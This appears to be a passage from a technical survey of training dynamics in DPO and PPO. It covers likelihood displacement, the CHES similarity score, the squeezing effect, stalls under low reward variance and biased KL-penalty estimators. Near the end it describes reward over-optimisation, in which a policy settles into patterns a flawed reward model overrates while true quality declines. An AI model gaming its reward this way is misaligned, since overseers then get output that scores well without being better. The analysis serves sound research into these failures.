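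Training the unembeddings as well counteracts displacement. It adds the nonnegative term (1 − p_w + p_l)‖h‖² to the chosen token's rate, where p_w and p_l are the current probabilities of the chosen and rejected tokens. In the example this term equals 0.15‖h‖², so "No" would stop losing probability if h were longer than 0.5. Yuan and colleagues proved that the chosen token can't lose probability if only the unembeddings change. Displacement from a single pair of one-token answers therefore requires the hidden embedding to change during training.

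The theory treats each hidden embedding as a free parameter that learns at the same rate as the output weights. In a transformer, this embedding depends on billions of shared weights and may change much faster or slower than the theory assumes. The theorems explain how displacement can arise, but they do not let us predict from the unembeddings alone whether it will occur in a given model.

### A similarity score for longer responses

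For longer responses, the model computes a hidden embedding at every position and applies the same output weights to each one. An update that makes a rejected token less likely in one context therefore also changes the predictions in every context with a similar hidden embedding, including contexts within the chosen response.

Razin and colleagues prove that the chosen response's rate of change contains two sums of inner products. One pairs the hidden embeddings of the chosen response with those of the rejected response, and the other pairs those of the chosen response with each other. Each inner product has a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the model's token probabilities. The coefficients were mostly positive in the models and datasets they examined, so they set them all to 1. This gives the *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score:

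CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

where H_w and H_l are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions of the chosen and rejected responses. The formula has the same form as the condition for gradient entanglement, with summed hidden embeddings in place of scores. It is much cheaper to compute, because it needs only a forward pass through the model and no gradients.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES for each model and took five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles. They then trained each model with DPO on each subset separately, three times. For every model, ranking the subsets by CHES gave the same order as ranking them by displacement. The chosen responses became much less likely in the subsets with the highest scores and more likely in those with the lowest. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm,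 and with IPO.

Two other similarity measures, edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' final hidden embeddings, failed this test. Edit distance is the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, and Pal and colleagues had proposed it as an indicator in 2024. With either measure, the chosen responses gained probability in almost every subset. Similar wording is therefore not enough to identify the harmful pairs.

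However, CHES partly measures length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses were positive, so each additional token in the rejected response tends to raise the score. If every hidden embedding were the same vector of length 1, a chosen response of 10 tokens and a rejected one of 15 would score 150 − 100 = 50. With the lengths swapped, the score would be 150 − 225 = −75. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected responses. The experiment compared CHES with two other measures, but neither was the difference in length, so it is unclear how much of the score's success comes from length alone.

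In the theory, displacement also depends on the rest of the dataset. For one-token answers, adding a pair with a similar prompt can lower the chosen token's probability in two cases. The added pair may reject that same token, which contradicts the first pair. Or it may compare two other tokens, with its chosen token already more likely than its rejected one on the first prompt. Inconsistent data can therefore make displacement worse, in line with the first explanation, but displacement also occurs without such data.

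### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then looked for catastrophic displacement in a realistic task, training a model to refuse unsafe requests. They used Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already refused most such requests, and took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. Each model generated two responses per prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers always ranked a refusal above a non-refusal, and used a separate reward model to rank two responses of the same kind.

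DPO on these pairs lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on held-out prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness cannot explain the result, because Razin and colleagues trained the models only to refuse.

More than 70% of the prompts had produced two refusals. A pair of refusals resembles "No over Never" because DPO has to separate two responses with nearly the same meaning, and compliance can gain probability when both lose it. Training only on pairs of refusals again lowered the refusal rates, as did training only on pairs of non-refusals. The drop with non-refusals is less surprising, because nothing in a comparison between two compliant answers favours refusal.

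Pairs of similar responses also have the weakest labels, because a reward model may score two polite refusals almost equally. Uninformative comparisons and unfavourable geometry therefore tend to occur in the same pairs, which makes the two explanations hard to separate in practice. Random labels for these pairs gave similar results, so the reward model's particular choices were not responsible.

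The experiment also shows a limit of the common advice to train on the model's own responses. Razin and colleagues built their pairs from responses each model generated before this training began, and both models still came to refuse less often.

### Filtering the pairs or adding a supervised term

One remedy is to remove the harmful pairs. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, averaging the scores over length so that the filter would not simply favour long chosen responses. DPO on this subset raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but the rates fell again with larger shares. Pairs with two responses of the same kind, such as two refusals, generally had higher scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal. Discarding all such same-kind pairs might therefore achieve much of the benefit without CHES.

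The other remedy is to add a supervised term, −λ log π_θ(y_w|x), to the DPO loss, which directly rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely. With the score s_w from the previous section, this term adds λ‖s_w‖² to the rate of change of the chosen log-probability. In the earlier example, where the scores had lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, DPO changed the chosen log-probability at a rate of −0.2c, where c is the weight in the DPO gradient. Any λ above 0.2c reverses that fall. With β = 0.1, c is 0.05 at the start of training, so the threshold is λ = 0.01.

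The supervised term is weaker when the chosen response is already very likely, because its score is then short. In the "No over Never" example, s_w has length only 0.075, so reversing the fall takes a λ of about 6.7c, or 0.33 for the same β. The supervised term may be similarly weak for a model that already refuses most unsafe requests.

CPO, RPO and BoNBoN all apply this remedy by including a supervised term, and Pang and colleagues added one to DPO for reasoning tasks. Pal and colleagues' DPOP instead gives the chosen response extra weight, but only while its log-probability is below its initial value. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes adding a supervised term to DPO with a weight of 0.2.

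In the refusal experiment, the supervised term prevented the fall in refusal rates, but filtering raised them more. DPO also avoided displacement on SORRY-Bench's own "gold" responses, which came from many different models and had human labels. Better data can therefore solve the problem even if geometry causes it. The supervised term, however, lets developers use all their pairs. The experiment covered only one narrow task, and Razin and colleagues leave open whether CHES filtering improves general instruction following.

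### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) propose a different mechanism, which depends on the shape of the softmax function. When a gradient step lowers one response's log-probability, it reduces that response's logit and raises every other response's logit in proportion to that other response's current probability. After normalisation, the most likely of the other responses always gains probability. Less likely ones can lose probability, even though the step did not target them, because their logits rise less. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect*.

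Suppose three responses have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, each with its own logit. The table shows the result of one step of size 1 in four cases.

| Step | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Push the third down | 95.6% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| Push the first down | 88.2% | 10.7% | 1.1% |
| Push the third down and the second up | 78.4% | 21.3% | 0.3% |

Pushing down the 1% response frees less than one percentage point, yet the leading response gains more than five. Most of that gain comes from the second response, which loses over half of its probability. If judges preferred the second response, the step would have made it less likely without comparing it with the leader. Pushing down the 90% response instead raises both alternatives. The shift toward the leading response is worst when the rejected response is already unlikely, which is common when another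 model or a person wrote it.

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 pairs from each of two preference datasets. They tracked the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, rephrasings of both, answers to other questions and random sentences. During DPO, all of these eventually became less likely. Rephrasings of the chosen response lost probability faster than the response itself, which DPO directly pushed up.

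The missing probability went to the model's most likely next tokens. Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, and the sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. These tokens reflect tendencies the model had before preference training, and they need not form a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this shift is why some models start repeating phrases after DPO. Squeezing was stronger in models that had gone through more epochs of supervised fine-tuning beforehand, and so had more concentrated probabilities.

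The paper therefore proposes an unusual remedy, which is to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO. This makes the rejected responses more likely, so DPO does less damage when it lowers their probability. With ChatGPT as the judge, the model with this extra fine-tuning won 47% of comparisons with the standard model before DPO, and 69% after both models had four epochs of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47% and 60%, so the size of the benefit depends on the judge.

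### Can squeezing explain displacement?

Razin and colleagues object that the squeezing calculation omits half of the DPO step. In the last row of the table, the loss also pushes the second response up, and its probability rises to 21.3% instead of falling to 4.3%. The two halves of the step push the leading response in opposite directions, and these pushes cancel. Razin and colleagues prove that they always cancel in the linear model that Ren and Sutherland used, if there is one prompt with one-token answers and h is fixed.

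Ren and Sutherland accept the cancellation when both pushes occur in the same context, but argue that squeezing still dominates when the contexts differ. In longer responses, the contexts differ after the first token on which the two responses disagree. If two contexts had perpendicular hidden embeddings, changing the output weights to lower a token's probability in one would not affect the other. So squeezing can harm the chosen response only if the contexts are similar enough for the downward push to carry over and the upward push does not cancel it.

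Razin and colleagues' coefficients show when this can happen. Suppose that every position in both responses has the same hidden embedding and the same probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The chosen response consists entirely of the 9% token, and the rejected one of the 1% token. If training changes only the output weights, the chosen token's log-probability changes at a rate proportional to

1.64·n_w − 0.72·n_l,

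where n_w and n_l are the lengths of the two responses. The chosen token gains if the lengths are equal, but loses if the rejected response is more than about 2.3 times as long. The excess downward pushes have no upward pushes to cancel them, so squeezing takes over. The two accounts are therefore compatible. Squeezing describes how a downward push redistributes probability within one context, and the similarity of hidden embeddings determines how far that push spreads to others.

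They differ more on the value of on-policy data. If squeezing is the cause, rejected responses sampled from the model itself should be safer, because they start out more likely. *3D-Properties* (2024) similarly argues that these responses take longer to become very unlikely. The paper acknowledges that its toy model, which uses starting probabilities of 0.12 for on-policy responses and 0.02 for off-policy ones, shows stronger effects than real training does. On-policy data may reduce squeezing, but the refusal experiment shows that on-policy pairs can still cause catastrophic displacement if the two responses are too similar.

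### How often displacement does harm

Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO and similar methods successfully to improve instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there and needs no correction. Most open-ended questions have many good answers, so a model can move away from the one in the dataset without becoming worse. The single-pair test by Kim and colleagues, in which a paraphrase of the chosen response also gained probability, is consistent with this.

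In mathematics and reasoning tasks, few responses are correct, so when a correct solution loses probability, almost all of it goes to wrong ones. Razin and colleagues cite several earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on such tasks, and regard these drops as cases of catastrophic displacement.

Lowering the probability of rejected responses can also be useful in itself. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) splits the DPO gradient into a part that raises the probability of chosen responses and a part that lowers that of rejected ones. On Qwen3-1.7B, the first part was aligned early in training with the gradient of the outcomes being tracked, and the second part became aligned later. A remedy that weakens the second part might therefore remove some of what the model learns from DPO late in training.

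Later studies still find the effect but disagree about the remedy. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly at first and then falls, while the rejected response's falls throughout. If this pattern is general, stopping early could avoid part of the loss. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) attributes squeezing in models that process both images and text to "easy negatives", rejected responses that the model already separates well from the chosen ones but whose gradients remain large and noisy. On this account, preference optimisation has no inherent flaw, and limiting these gradients would be enough to prevent squeezing.

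Two papers from 2026 look for other remedies. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both responses towards zero, and proposes replacing the KL divergence with a different penalty, which would change the objective as well as the gradient steps. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, from September, still calls displacement a critical issue and links it to response pairs that the model represents as similar. These papers show that the problem remains open, but the most striking evidence of harm, the fall in refusals, comes from two small models released in 2024.

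Some of the harm may come from treating a near-tie as a clear win. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives an example in which the chosen response has a reward of 0.95 and the rejected one 0.91, on a scale from 0 to 1. If these were Bradley-Terry rewards, judges would prefer the first only 51% of the time, but a single label makes the preference look certain. After standard DPO in this example, the model's answers became verbose and earned low rewards. Lan's method, MaPPO, uses the known rewards to adjust the weight on the rejected response. He reports consistent improvements on three standard benchmarks. These benchmarks measure general answer quality and do not isolate displacement.

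A related problem occurs in online reinforcement learning. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and lowers the probability of the worse ones. He describes a "lazy" form of displacement, in which correct answers gain little probability or lose some because incorrect answers contain many of the same useful tokens. The proposed correction reduces the penalty on those tokens, and it improved average scores on mathematics tests for several Qwen2.5 models.

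## Why PPO can stall or aim at a different optimum

Developers use PPO to maximise the KL-regularised objective J itself, so one might expect its updates to lead to π*. For a single prompt, the exact gradient of J is

∇J = E_π[(r(y) − βℓ(y)) s_y], with ℓ(y) = log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where s_y is the score of response y. The bracket is the reward after the penalty. Scores average to zero over the policy's own responses, so adding a constant to the bracket changes nothing. If every response has its own logit and some probability, the gradient is therefore zero only when all responses have the same penalised reward, which happens only at π*. Exact gradient ascent on such a policy can be slow, but it has nowhere else to stop.

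PPO departs from this formula because it clips its updates, estimates advantages with a learned value function, and measures the penalty on sampled responses.

### Clipping and the value function

At the start of an iteration, π equals π_old and no clip is active, so with exact advantages the first step follows the true gradient. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, bound the error of later steps. They leave out the KL penalty and treat each response as one action. The gradient of the clipped objective then differs from that of the expected reward by at most

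(12NG/ε)·TV(π, π_old).

Here N is the number of tokens in the response, G is the greatest sensitivity of the network's logits to its parameters, and TV is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the three-response example, the first clipped iteration moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.24, 0.16), a TV distance of 0.1. With N = G = 1 and ε = 0.2, the bound is 6. The true reward gradient at the new policy has length 0.30, and the clipped objective is flat just beyond that point, so the actual error is 0.30. The bound is loose, but it correctly implies that the error vanishes as the steps shrink. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) similarly finds that clipping in PPO and GRPO has no effect on the leading-order dynamics in the small-step limit.

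Clipping alone also leaves π* in place. All exact advantages are zero there, so the clipped objective gives the policy no reason to move.

Clipping can bias the update when advantages are estimated from samples. Suppose a token's true advantage is +0.2, but two sampled continuations give estimates of +1.2 and −0.8. While the probability ratio ρ is within the clipping range, the upward and downward pushes average to +0.2. At ρ = 1.25, clipping removes the upward push but keeps the downward one, so the average becomes −0.4. This moves ρ back towards the edge of the range, so the main effect is a shorter step. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, also notes this bias and adds that ratios become more extreme in long responses and when the data come from an older policy.

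Errors in the value function V can change where training stops. Let e(s) be V's error on the text s, and set γ = 1. Substituting V into the formula for the advantage Â_t gives an expected error of

−e(s_t) + (1 − λ)[e(s_{t+1}) + λe(s_{t+2}) + λ²e(s_{t+3}) + …].

The first term is the same whichever token comes next, so it doesn't bias the gradient. The second depends on the chosen token and disappears only when λ = 1. Suppose V overestimates the value of every unfinished text that contains a certain phrase by 0.5. With λ = 0.95 and 20 tokens still to come, the token that completes the phrase gets an advantage that is 0.32 too high. PPO would then make that phrase more likely even at π*. A larger λ reduces the bias but makes the estimates noisier, and V must also track a changing policy.

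These approximations may do little harm in practice. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) describe PPO's motivation as heuristic and its treatment of the KL constraint as ad hoc. They designed an alternative that learns the value of each token under KL regularisation. In tests on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, it optimised the RLHF objective about as well as PPO, although a language-model judge preferred its answers more often. Because these tests only compared the two methods with each other, both could have stopped equally far from π*.

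### Prompts whose rewards barely vary

A more serious obstacle remains even with exact gradients. Razin and colleagues prove in their 2023 paper that the gradient of a prompt's expected reward has length at most

6NG·SD^(2/3),

where SD is the standard deviation of the reward over the policy's responses to that prompt. The gradient weights each response's score by how far its reward lies above or below the average. If all the likely responses earn about the same reward, their weights are close to zero, and better responses that the policy almost never gives contribute very little. The bound holds whether the shared reward is high or low. PPO's gradient satisfies the same bound plus the clipping error above. The KL penalty does not help at the start of training either, because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference.

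Razin and colleagues looked for this effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets, including NarrativeQA (answering questions about a passage) and ToTTo (describing a table in one sentence), contained many prompts for which the reward was low on average and barely varied between responses. The pretrained models often continued the input text instead of doing the task, so nearly all of their responses received the same low reward.

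The researchers then measured the correlation between a prompt's initial reward variation and the change in its average reward during training. It was 0.48 on NarrativeQA and 0.46 on ToTTo with PPO, but only 0.05 and 0.16 with supervised fine-tuning. PPO therefore tended to change average reward less on prompts with low initial variation, as the bound predicts, while supervised fine-tuning changed it more evenly across prompts.

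These correlations could also arise because PPO rarely sampled a good response. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the exact gradient. They used a small network on handwritten digits, an image network on CIFAR10 and a small BERT model on sentence similarity. They first trained each model on randomly chosen labels, then rewarded it for a label that, for some inputs, it had never learned to give. Even without sampling error, reinforcement learning failed in all three tasks to achieve a high reward on the low-variation inputs in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training soon reached the maximum.

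Larger steps did not help on NarrativeQA. The table shows the average training reward, with the best of three settings for each remedy other than supervised fine-tuning:

| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| PPO with default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.053 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 0.077 |
| Bonus for varied output | 0.080 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then PPO | 0.537 |

A higher learning rate and Adam both rescale the whole batch's gradient, so prompts with tiny gradients still contribute little compared with the others. Supervised fine-tuning instead makes good responses likely enough for PPO to learn from them. Using 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps before PPO still gave 96% of the final reward reached with full supervised fine-tuning and PPO. The PPO stage itself improved the reward roughly 5 to 18 times as much after supervised training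 as without it, so the benefit did not come only from the labels.

These experiments are strong evidence that the stall can occur, but they don't show how often it affects current systems. They used small models without rewards learned from human feedback, and most RLHF pipelines already start with supervised fine-tuning.

### A correct answer with probability 0.001

The following case shows how far a stalled policy can be from the optimum. Suppose the reference policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.001 and a wrong one otherwise. Let the rewards be 1 and 0, and let β = 0.1. The KL-optimal policy multiplies the correct answer's weight by e^10, or about 22,026, which gives

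π*(correct) = 22.03/(22.03 + 0.999) = 0.957.

Under the exact-optimizer assumption, the trained model should therefore almost always answer correctly. If p is the current probability of the correct answer and z = log[p/(1 − p)] is its log-odds, the expected reward is p, and its derivative with respect to z is p(1 − p). This derivative is 0.001 at the start and 0.25 at p = 0.5, so the initial gradient is about 250 times smaller. With these rewards, the derivative also equals the reward variance. The general bound changes less, from 3.8 at p = 0.5 to 0.6 at the start.

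With exact gradients of J and a learning rate of 1 on z, raising p from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 1,150 steps, and reaching 0.9 takes only about 85 more. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct answer has a gradient of 1 − p, which starts at 0.999, so p reaches 0.5 in about eight steps. Razin and colleagues prove a similar separation for linear models, where the time grows at least as fast as 1/SD² for reinforcement learning but only like log(1/SD) for supervised training.

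DPO doesn't stall in this way if its data include the rare correct answer. When that answer is the chosen response in a pair, the initial gradient in z is β/2, whatever the value of p. PPO has to sample the correct answer itself. With eight samples per batch, only about one batch in 125 contains a correct answer. That batch produces a large update, but the others contain no evidence that a correct answer exists.

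A policy with low reward variance can be close to π*. If all rewards lie within 0.01 of each other and β = 0.1, the ratio of any two answers' probabilities changes by at most about 10% between the untrained policy and π*, so the untrained policy is already close. In the rare-answer case, by contrast, the untrained policy's objective is 0.001 and the maximum is 0.314. The gradient starts small in both cases, so a small gradient is not evidence that training has nearly finished.

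### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. Accuracy doesn't depend on how widely the rewards differ, but the speed of policy-gradient training does. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the time needed to raise any expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

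(initial reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the variance comes from the reward model and is averaged over the training prompts. The result holds for general autoregressive models in the limit of small steps with exact gradients. A small gradient at the start would not be enough to prove this, since the gradient might grow quickly once training begins. The proof therefore shows that the higher derivatives are small as well.

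Consider three responses with the following probabilities and rewards:

| Response | Probability | True reward | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| B | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The accurate reward model ranks every pair correctly but hardly distinguishes A from B, the two responses the policy gives. The less accurate model wrongly ranks C above B but clearly separates A from B. If each response has its own logit, the true reward initially rises about 50 times faster with the less accurate model. Rescaling the rewards to a common range would not remove this difference, because both models' rewards already span about one point.

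With no KL penalty, the optimal policy under either reward model always answers A, so theory that assumes exact optimisation predicts the same result for both. With β = 0.1, the optima differ, and the optimal policy for the accurate model answers A only 55% of the time, because a reward difference of 0.02 is small compared with the penalty. Some of what looks like slow learning in practice may therefore occur because the penalty has changed the optimum.

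For policies with separate logits, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. They also prove that the best reward model can differ between language models, because reward variance depends on which responses are likely. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, a proxy reward model with higher variance gave better results than the true reward. A more accurate model still has an advantage in long training runs, because an inaccurate one can eventually lead the policy towards responses that it overrates, such as C if B were the only alternative.

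### Differentiating an estimate of the KL divergence

The standard PPO implementation deducts the penalty βℓ(y) from the reward and holds it constant when computing the gradient. Averaged over fresh responses, this gives the exact penalty term in ∇J. Other implementations, including common versions of GRPO, add an estimate of the KL divergence to the loss and differentiate it automatically. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that this usually gives the wrong gradient.

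Let k(y) be an estimator whose average over the policy's responses is the KL divergence. That average depends on the parameters in two ways, because they affect both the value of k and how often the policy gives each response. By the product rule,

∇E_π[k] = E_π[∇k] + E_π[k s_y].

Once the program has sampled the responses, automatic differentiation computes only the first term. Three estimators are in common use:

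| Name | Formula | Average equals KL(π‖π_ref) | Expected gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | ℓ | Yes | 0 |
| k2 | ℓ²/2 | No | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) |
| k3 | e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ | Yes | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) |

The reference policy is fixed, so ∇ℓ = s_y. The gradient of k1 is therefore s_y, which averages to zero. Using k1 as a loss thus adds noise but no penalty. The gradient of k2 is ℓ s_y, which averages to the correct gradient even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence.

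For k3, the gradient is (1 − e^(−ℓ)) s_y. The term s_y again averages to zero. Since e^(−ℓ) equals π_ref/π, averaging the other term over π gives −E_ref[s_y], which is the gradient of the *forward* KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), whereas J uses the *reverse* one, KL(π‖π_ref). Tang and Munos call the regularising effect of k3 incidental. Its extra term e^(−ℓ) − 1 averages to zero and serves only to reduce noise in the estimate. Multiplying that term by any constant a leaves the average estimate unchanged but multiplies the expected gradient by a.

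*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the estimators by the coefficient that multiplies each score. The correct coefficient is ℓ, which k3 approximates as 1 − e^(−ℓ). This approximation is accurate only when ℓ is near zero. For a response that has become ten times more likely than under the reference, the correct coefficient is 2.3 and k3's is 0.9. For one that has become ten times less likely, they are −2.3 and −9. A k3 loss therefore resists large increases in probability too weakly and large decreases too strongly.

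### Where the k3 loss leads

With a k3 loss, exact gradient ascent maximises expected reward minus β times the forward KL divergence. Setting the coefficient of every score to the same constant gives the optimum

π(y) = βπ_ref(y)/(c − r(y)),

where c makes the probabilities sum to one. In the first three-response example, this is (0.707, 0.176, 0.117), close to π* = (0.731, 0.161, 0.108). In the rare-answer case, the correct answer's probability is 0.900 instead of 0.957. The optimality gap is only 0.003, so the wrong estimator does far less harm there than the stall.

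The difference can be much larger for responses the reward is meant to suppress. Suppose a harmful response has reference probability 0.3 and reward −10, all other responses have reward 0, and β = 1. Then π* gives the harmful response a probability of 0.002%, but the optimum with k3 gives it 2.8%, about 1,400 times as much. The exponential in the formula for π* almost eliminates very bad responses, whereas under the forward penalty their probability falls only in inverse proportion to c − r.

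Capping the penalty can also move the optimum. Tang and colleagues point out that limiting ℓ to between −τ and τ causes a mismatch with J that more data cannot remove. If τ = 4 in the rare-answer case, the penalised reward is always at least 0.6 for the correct answer and at most 0.4 for a wrong one, so training would push the correct answer's probability to 1. With τ = 10, the cap would not affect π*, where the largest log-ratio is 6.9.

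### Measured effects of the estimators

Tang and Munos tested the calculations on a problem with 100 possible responses, where they could compute π* exactly. With the correct gradient, the policy moved closer to π* and settled at a distance that shrank as they drew more samples per step. With k3 as a loss, the policy approached the forward-KL optimum, and more samples did not bring it closer to π*.

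The effect on language models depended on how far the policy was from the reference. When the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems, the k3 loss and the correct gradient achieved similar rewards at the same KL divergence. This was expected because the two divergences are nearly equal when the policies are close. The researchers then trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, with the two policies starting much further apart. The correct gradient for each token steadily reduced the reverse divergence, but the k3 loss made little progress.

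The second experiment also showed a drawback of treating tokens separately. Early tokens determine the later contexts, and the policy may be much further from the reference in some contexts than in others. The full gradient therefore multiplies each token's score by the sum of its own log-ratio and those of all later tokens. A loss that includes only the token's own log-ratio omits the effect on later tokens, even if it uses k2. Liu and colleagues prove that k2 as a loss matches the usual PPO penalty, but their proof treats the whole response as one action, so it does not cover this case. In Tang and Munos's experiment, including the later tokens' log-ratios reduced the divergence faster.

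Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, made a larger comparison using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained both models on mathematics problems with REINFORCE leave-one-out, a policy-gradient method without a learned value function, so differences in V could not affect the results. They tried k1 and k3 both as a loss and as a deduction from the reward:

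| Estimator | Where it enters | Correct expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | No | Unstable in some runs |
| k3 | Reward | No | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 | Loss | No | Stable |

When k3 is in the reward, the program computes only the second term of the product rule, which suggests why k3 fails there. The expected gradient of that term is ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π). The first part keeps the policy near the reference, but the second pushes it away. For a response whose probability has fallen to a tenth of its reference value, k3 is 6.7, so the program subtracts a large penalty from its reward, and the next update makes a response that is already too rare even rarer.

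Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward led to better models. Compared with k3 as a loss at β = 0.05, it increased Qwen's accuracy by a relative average of 6.2% on mathematics tests and 19.1% on science tests outside the training subject. For Llama, the gains were 15.9% and 3.7%. These results favour the correct gradient, but both versions used the same β, which may not restrain them equally. Lowering β also increased accuracy within each version, so part of the difference could come from a weaker effective penalty. Tang and Munos compared policies at equal divergence and found almost no difference in their low-divergence test.

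If sampling noise is the main problem, developers can reduce it without changing the expected gradient. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) derives an unbiased gradient estimator that averages over possible next tokens instead of relying only on the sampled one. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) uses the value of k3 and the gradient of k2, so the reported divergence is less noisy and training still uses the correct coefficient.

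### Responses from an older policy

All these gradients assume that the responses come from the policy being trained. In PPO, this stops being true after the first update on each batch. The mismatch is larger in asynchronous systems, where some machines generate responses while others update the model. Zhang adds that generation and training software can assign different probabilities to the same response even when the parameters are identical.

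For example, suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and the reference gives them equal probability. The old policy gave A a probability of 0.8, and the current policy gives it 0.6. The correct gradient of the reverse divergence with respect to A's log-odds is 0.097. On responses from the old policy, the expected gradient is 0.085 with k2, 0.083 with k3 and 0.200 with k1. The k1 gradient no longer averages to zero, so the k1 loss lowers the probabilities of the responses in the batch and pushes the policy away from π_old, regardless of π_ref. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also finds that all three gradients are biased on older responses, with k2 generally the least affected.

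The usual correction multiplies each estimate by the ratio ρ = π/π_old. If the program also differentiates this ratio, it recovers both terms of the product rule, and any unbiased estimator of the divergence gives the correct gradient. Liu and colleagues point out that PPO's clipped objective automatically applies this weight to a penalty inside the reward, whereas programs that use a separate KL loss commonly omit it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines which weights each form of the penalty needs. But for a long response, the correct ratio is a product of many token ratios, and Shah and colleagues warn that it can vary enormously. Using the token ratios separately reduces the noise but brings back some of the bias.

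Shah and colleagues also tested asynchronous training, in which none of their four versions has the correct gradient. They trained Qwen3-4B on number puzzles with delays of 5, 10 and 20 updates. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, with k1 as a loss, and with k3 in the reward. It remained stable with k1 in the reward or k3 as a loss. In a separate asynchronous run on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B, k1 in the reward again led to better test results than k3 as a loss. A biased penalty can therefore be useful even though it does not aim at π*.

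Zhang proposes fitting the policy to the logarithm of the KL-optimal formula with least squares, which avoids the ratios. If every response can occur in the data and the network can represent the target, the fit has the same optimum whichever policy generated the responses. However, the formula's reference is the policy that generated the data, not the original π_ref. Each exact update is therefore optimal relative to a recent policy, so the policy can drift further than a single penalised optimum would allow, as in Chen and colleagues' repeated rounds of IPO.

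## Collapse, stabilising tricks and early stopping in PPO

A PPO run with usable gradients and a correct KL penalty can still break down partway through. Developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training and return to an earlier one after a breakdown. Even when a run doesn't break down, they have to decide when to stop it. The released model may therefore depend as much on when training ended as on the objective J.

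### What a collapse looks like in the logs

During a run, engineers track average reward, response length, KL divergence from the reference policy, and the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its next token is. Two accounts from 2023 describe collapses that look almost opposite on these metrics.

In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter Chinese-language model with plain PPO. The training loss converged smoothly and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 did not judge the responses correspondingly better. The responses became longer, the KL divergence grew, and the model's perplexity on its own text fell. The policy had settled into a few fixed patterns that the reward model scored too highly.

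Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, saw the reward drop suddenly in a 3-billion-parameter model. Its responses became shorter because it refused to answer or broke off mid-sentence. The loss of the value function V jumped just before the collapse or at the same time.

These failures have different implications for the exact-optimum assumption. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, the optimiser raised the reward, and the fault lay in what the reward model measured. An analysis that assumes exact optimisation of a faulty reward would predict this kind of result. Lambert calls it over-optimisation and describes it as a recurring pattern in RLHF runs, in which the training reward keeps climbing while scores on other tests peak and then decline. When the training reward itself falls, as in Lin and colleagues' runs, the optimisation itself has failed, and no theory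 of the optimum describes the resulting policy.

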